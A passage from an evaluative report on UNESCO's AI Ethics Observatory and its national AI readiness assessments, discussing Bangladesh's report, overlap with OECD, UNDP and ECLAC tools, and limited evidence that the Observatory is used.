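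The contents of the reports are a better test, and Bangladesh's report is quite critical. Two government bodies organised its launch jointly with UNESCO and UNDP. According to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025), the report describes unstable internet and electricity outside Dhaka, a long-standing urban-rural divide, little high-performance computing and a shortage of specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and AI. UNESCO's representative in the country, Susan Vize, called for better datasets in Bangla and the languages of small ethnic communities, and for women and girls to participate fully in AI education and work. A senior official said the report would be important for finishing the national AI policy, which was still a draft.

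Press accounts of the report nevertheless gave different impressions of public trust. BSS, the state news agency, reported "high public confidence in government digital services". Jahangir wrote in a newspaper column, *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*, that the RAM "signals declining trust in public digital systems", and that institutions had not changed their practices after repeated leaks of public data. Trust can be high and falling at once, so the two accounts may not conflict. Jahangir belongs to AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, so he is not an independent judge of UNESCO's method, though he did criticise the government harshly.

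These examples show that government involvement does not prevent unfavourable findings. They cannot show what was softened before publication, or whether any government has withheld a finished report. The objection therefore has some merit, mainly because UNESCO has not published rules for settling disagreements with ministries.

Other organisations run similar databases, and there are more of them than in 2024. The OECD's policy navigator now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and includes an entry for UNESCO's Recommendation. The OECD's website also offers an AI incident monitor, a policy toolkit, an index of countries' progress on the OECD's own AI principles, and articles such as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* The incident monitor and policy navigator cover two of the four subjects in the Observatory's data hub.

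UNDP completed 26 of its own national assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). In Latin America, a regional index has measured AI development in 19 countries since 2023, according to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. The index covers governance, research and adoption, and unlike the RAM, it is designed to compare countries. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls the field "increasingly fragmented".

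UNESCO has not published a direct reply to the charge of duplication. The best argument for the Observatory is still that its assessments follow one method and refer to a standard that almost every country has adopted. This applies to the RAM reports and, to some extent, the Lab. It is much weaker for the data hub, because investment and patent figures have no particular connection to UNESCO's standard.

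The organisations do share some material. UNDP helped present the Bangladeshi assessment and three days later posted it on its own website as *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). A national contact point added *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) to the OECD's navigator in May 2026. According to the entry, Cambodia has no finalised national AI strategy. Sharing gives the reports more readers, but it also lets people find them without visiting the Observatory.

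### Evidence of use

Several outside organisations recommend the Observatory. Boyes suggested it to knowledge managers, and *Ethical AI and Librarianship*, a university guide for librarians from UWM, lists it among UNESCO's resources on ethical AI. The Hariri Foundation's 2026 reading list, *AI Reports Observatory*, pairs it with the RAM, which the foundation calls an "operational bridge from principle to national policy".

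This is modest evidence. It shows that people who compile resource lists know of the Observatory and consider it worth visiting, but not that anyone has changed a decision after reading it. UNESCO has not published visitor numbers or a user survey, and no independent evaluation is on record.

The evidence that governments use the RAM is stronger. Chile drew on its assessment for a national policy, and Bangladesh planned to do the same. Officials in both countries had taken part in the work, so they did not need a public website to learn the results. The Observatory would be more useful to people who had no part in an assessment, such as an official in a neighbouring country or a local campaigner, but there is no documented case of such a person using it.
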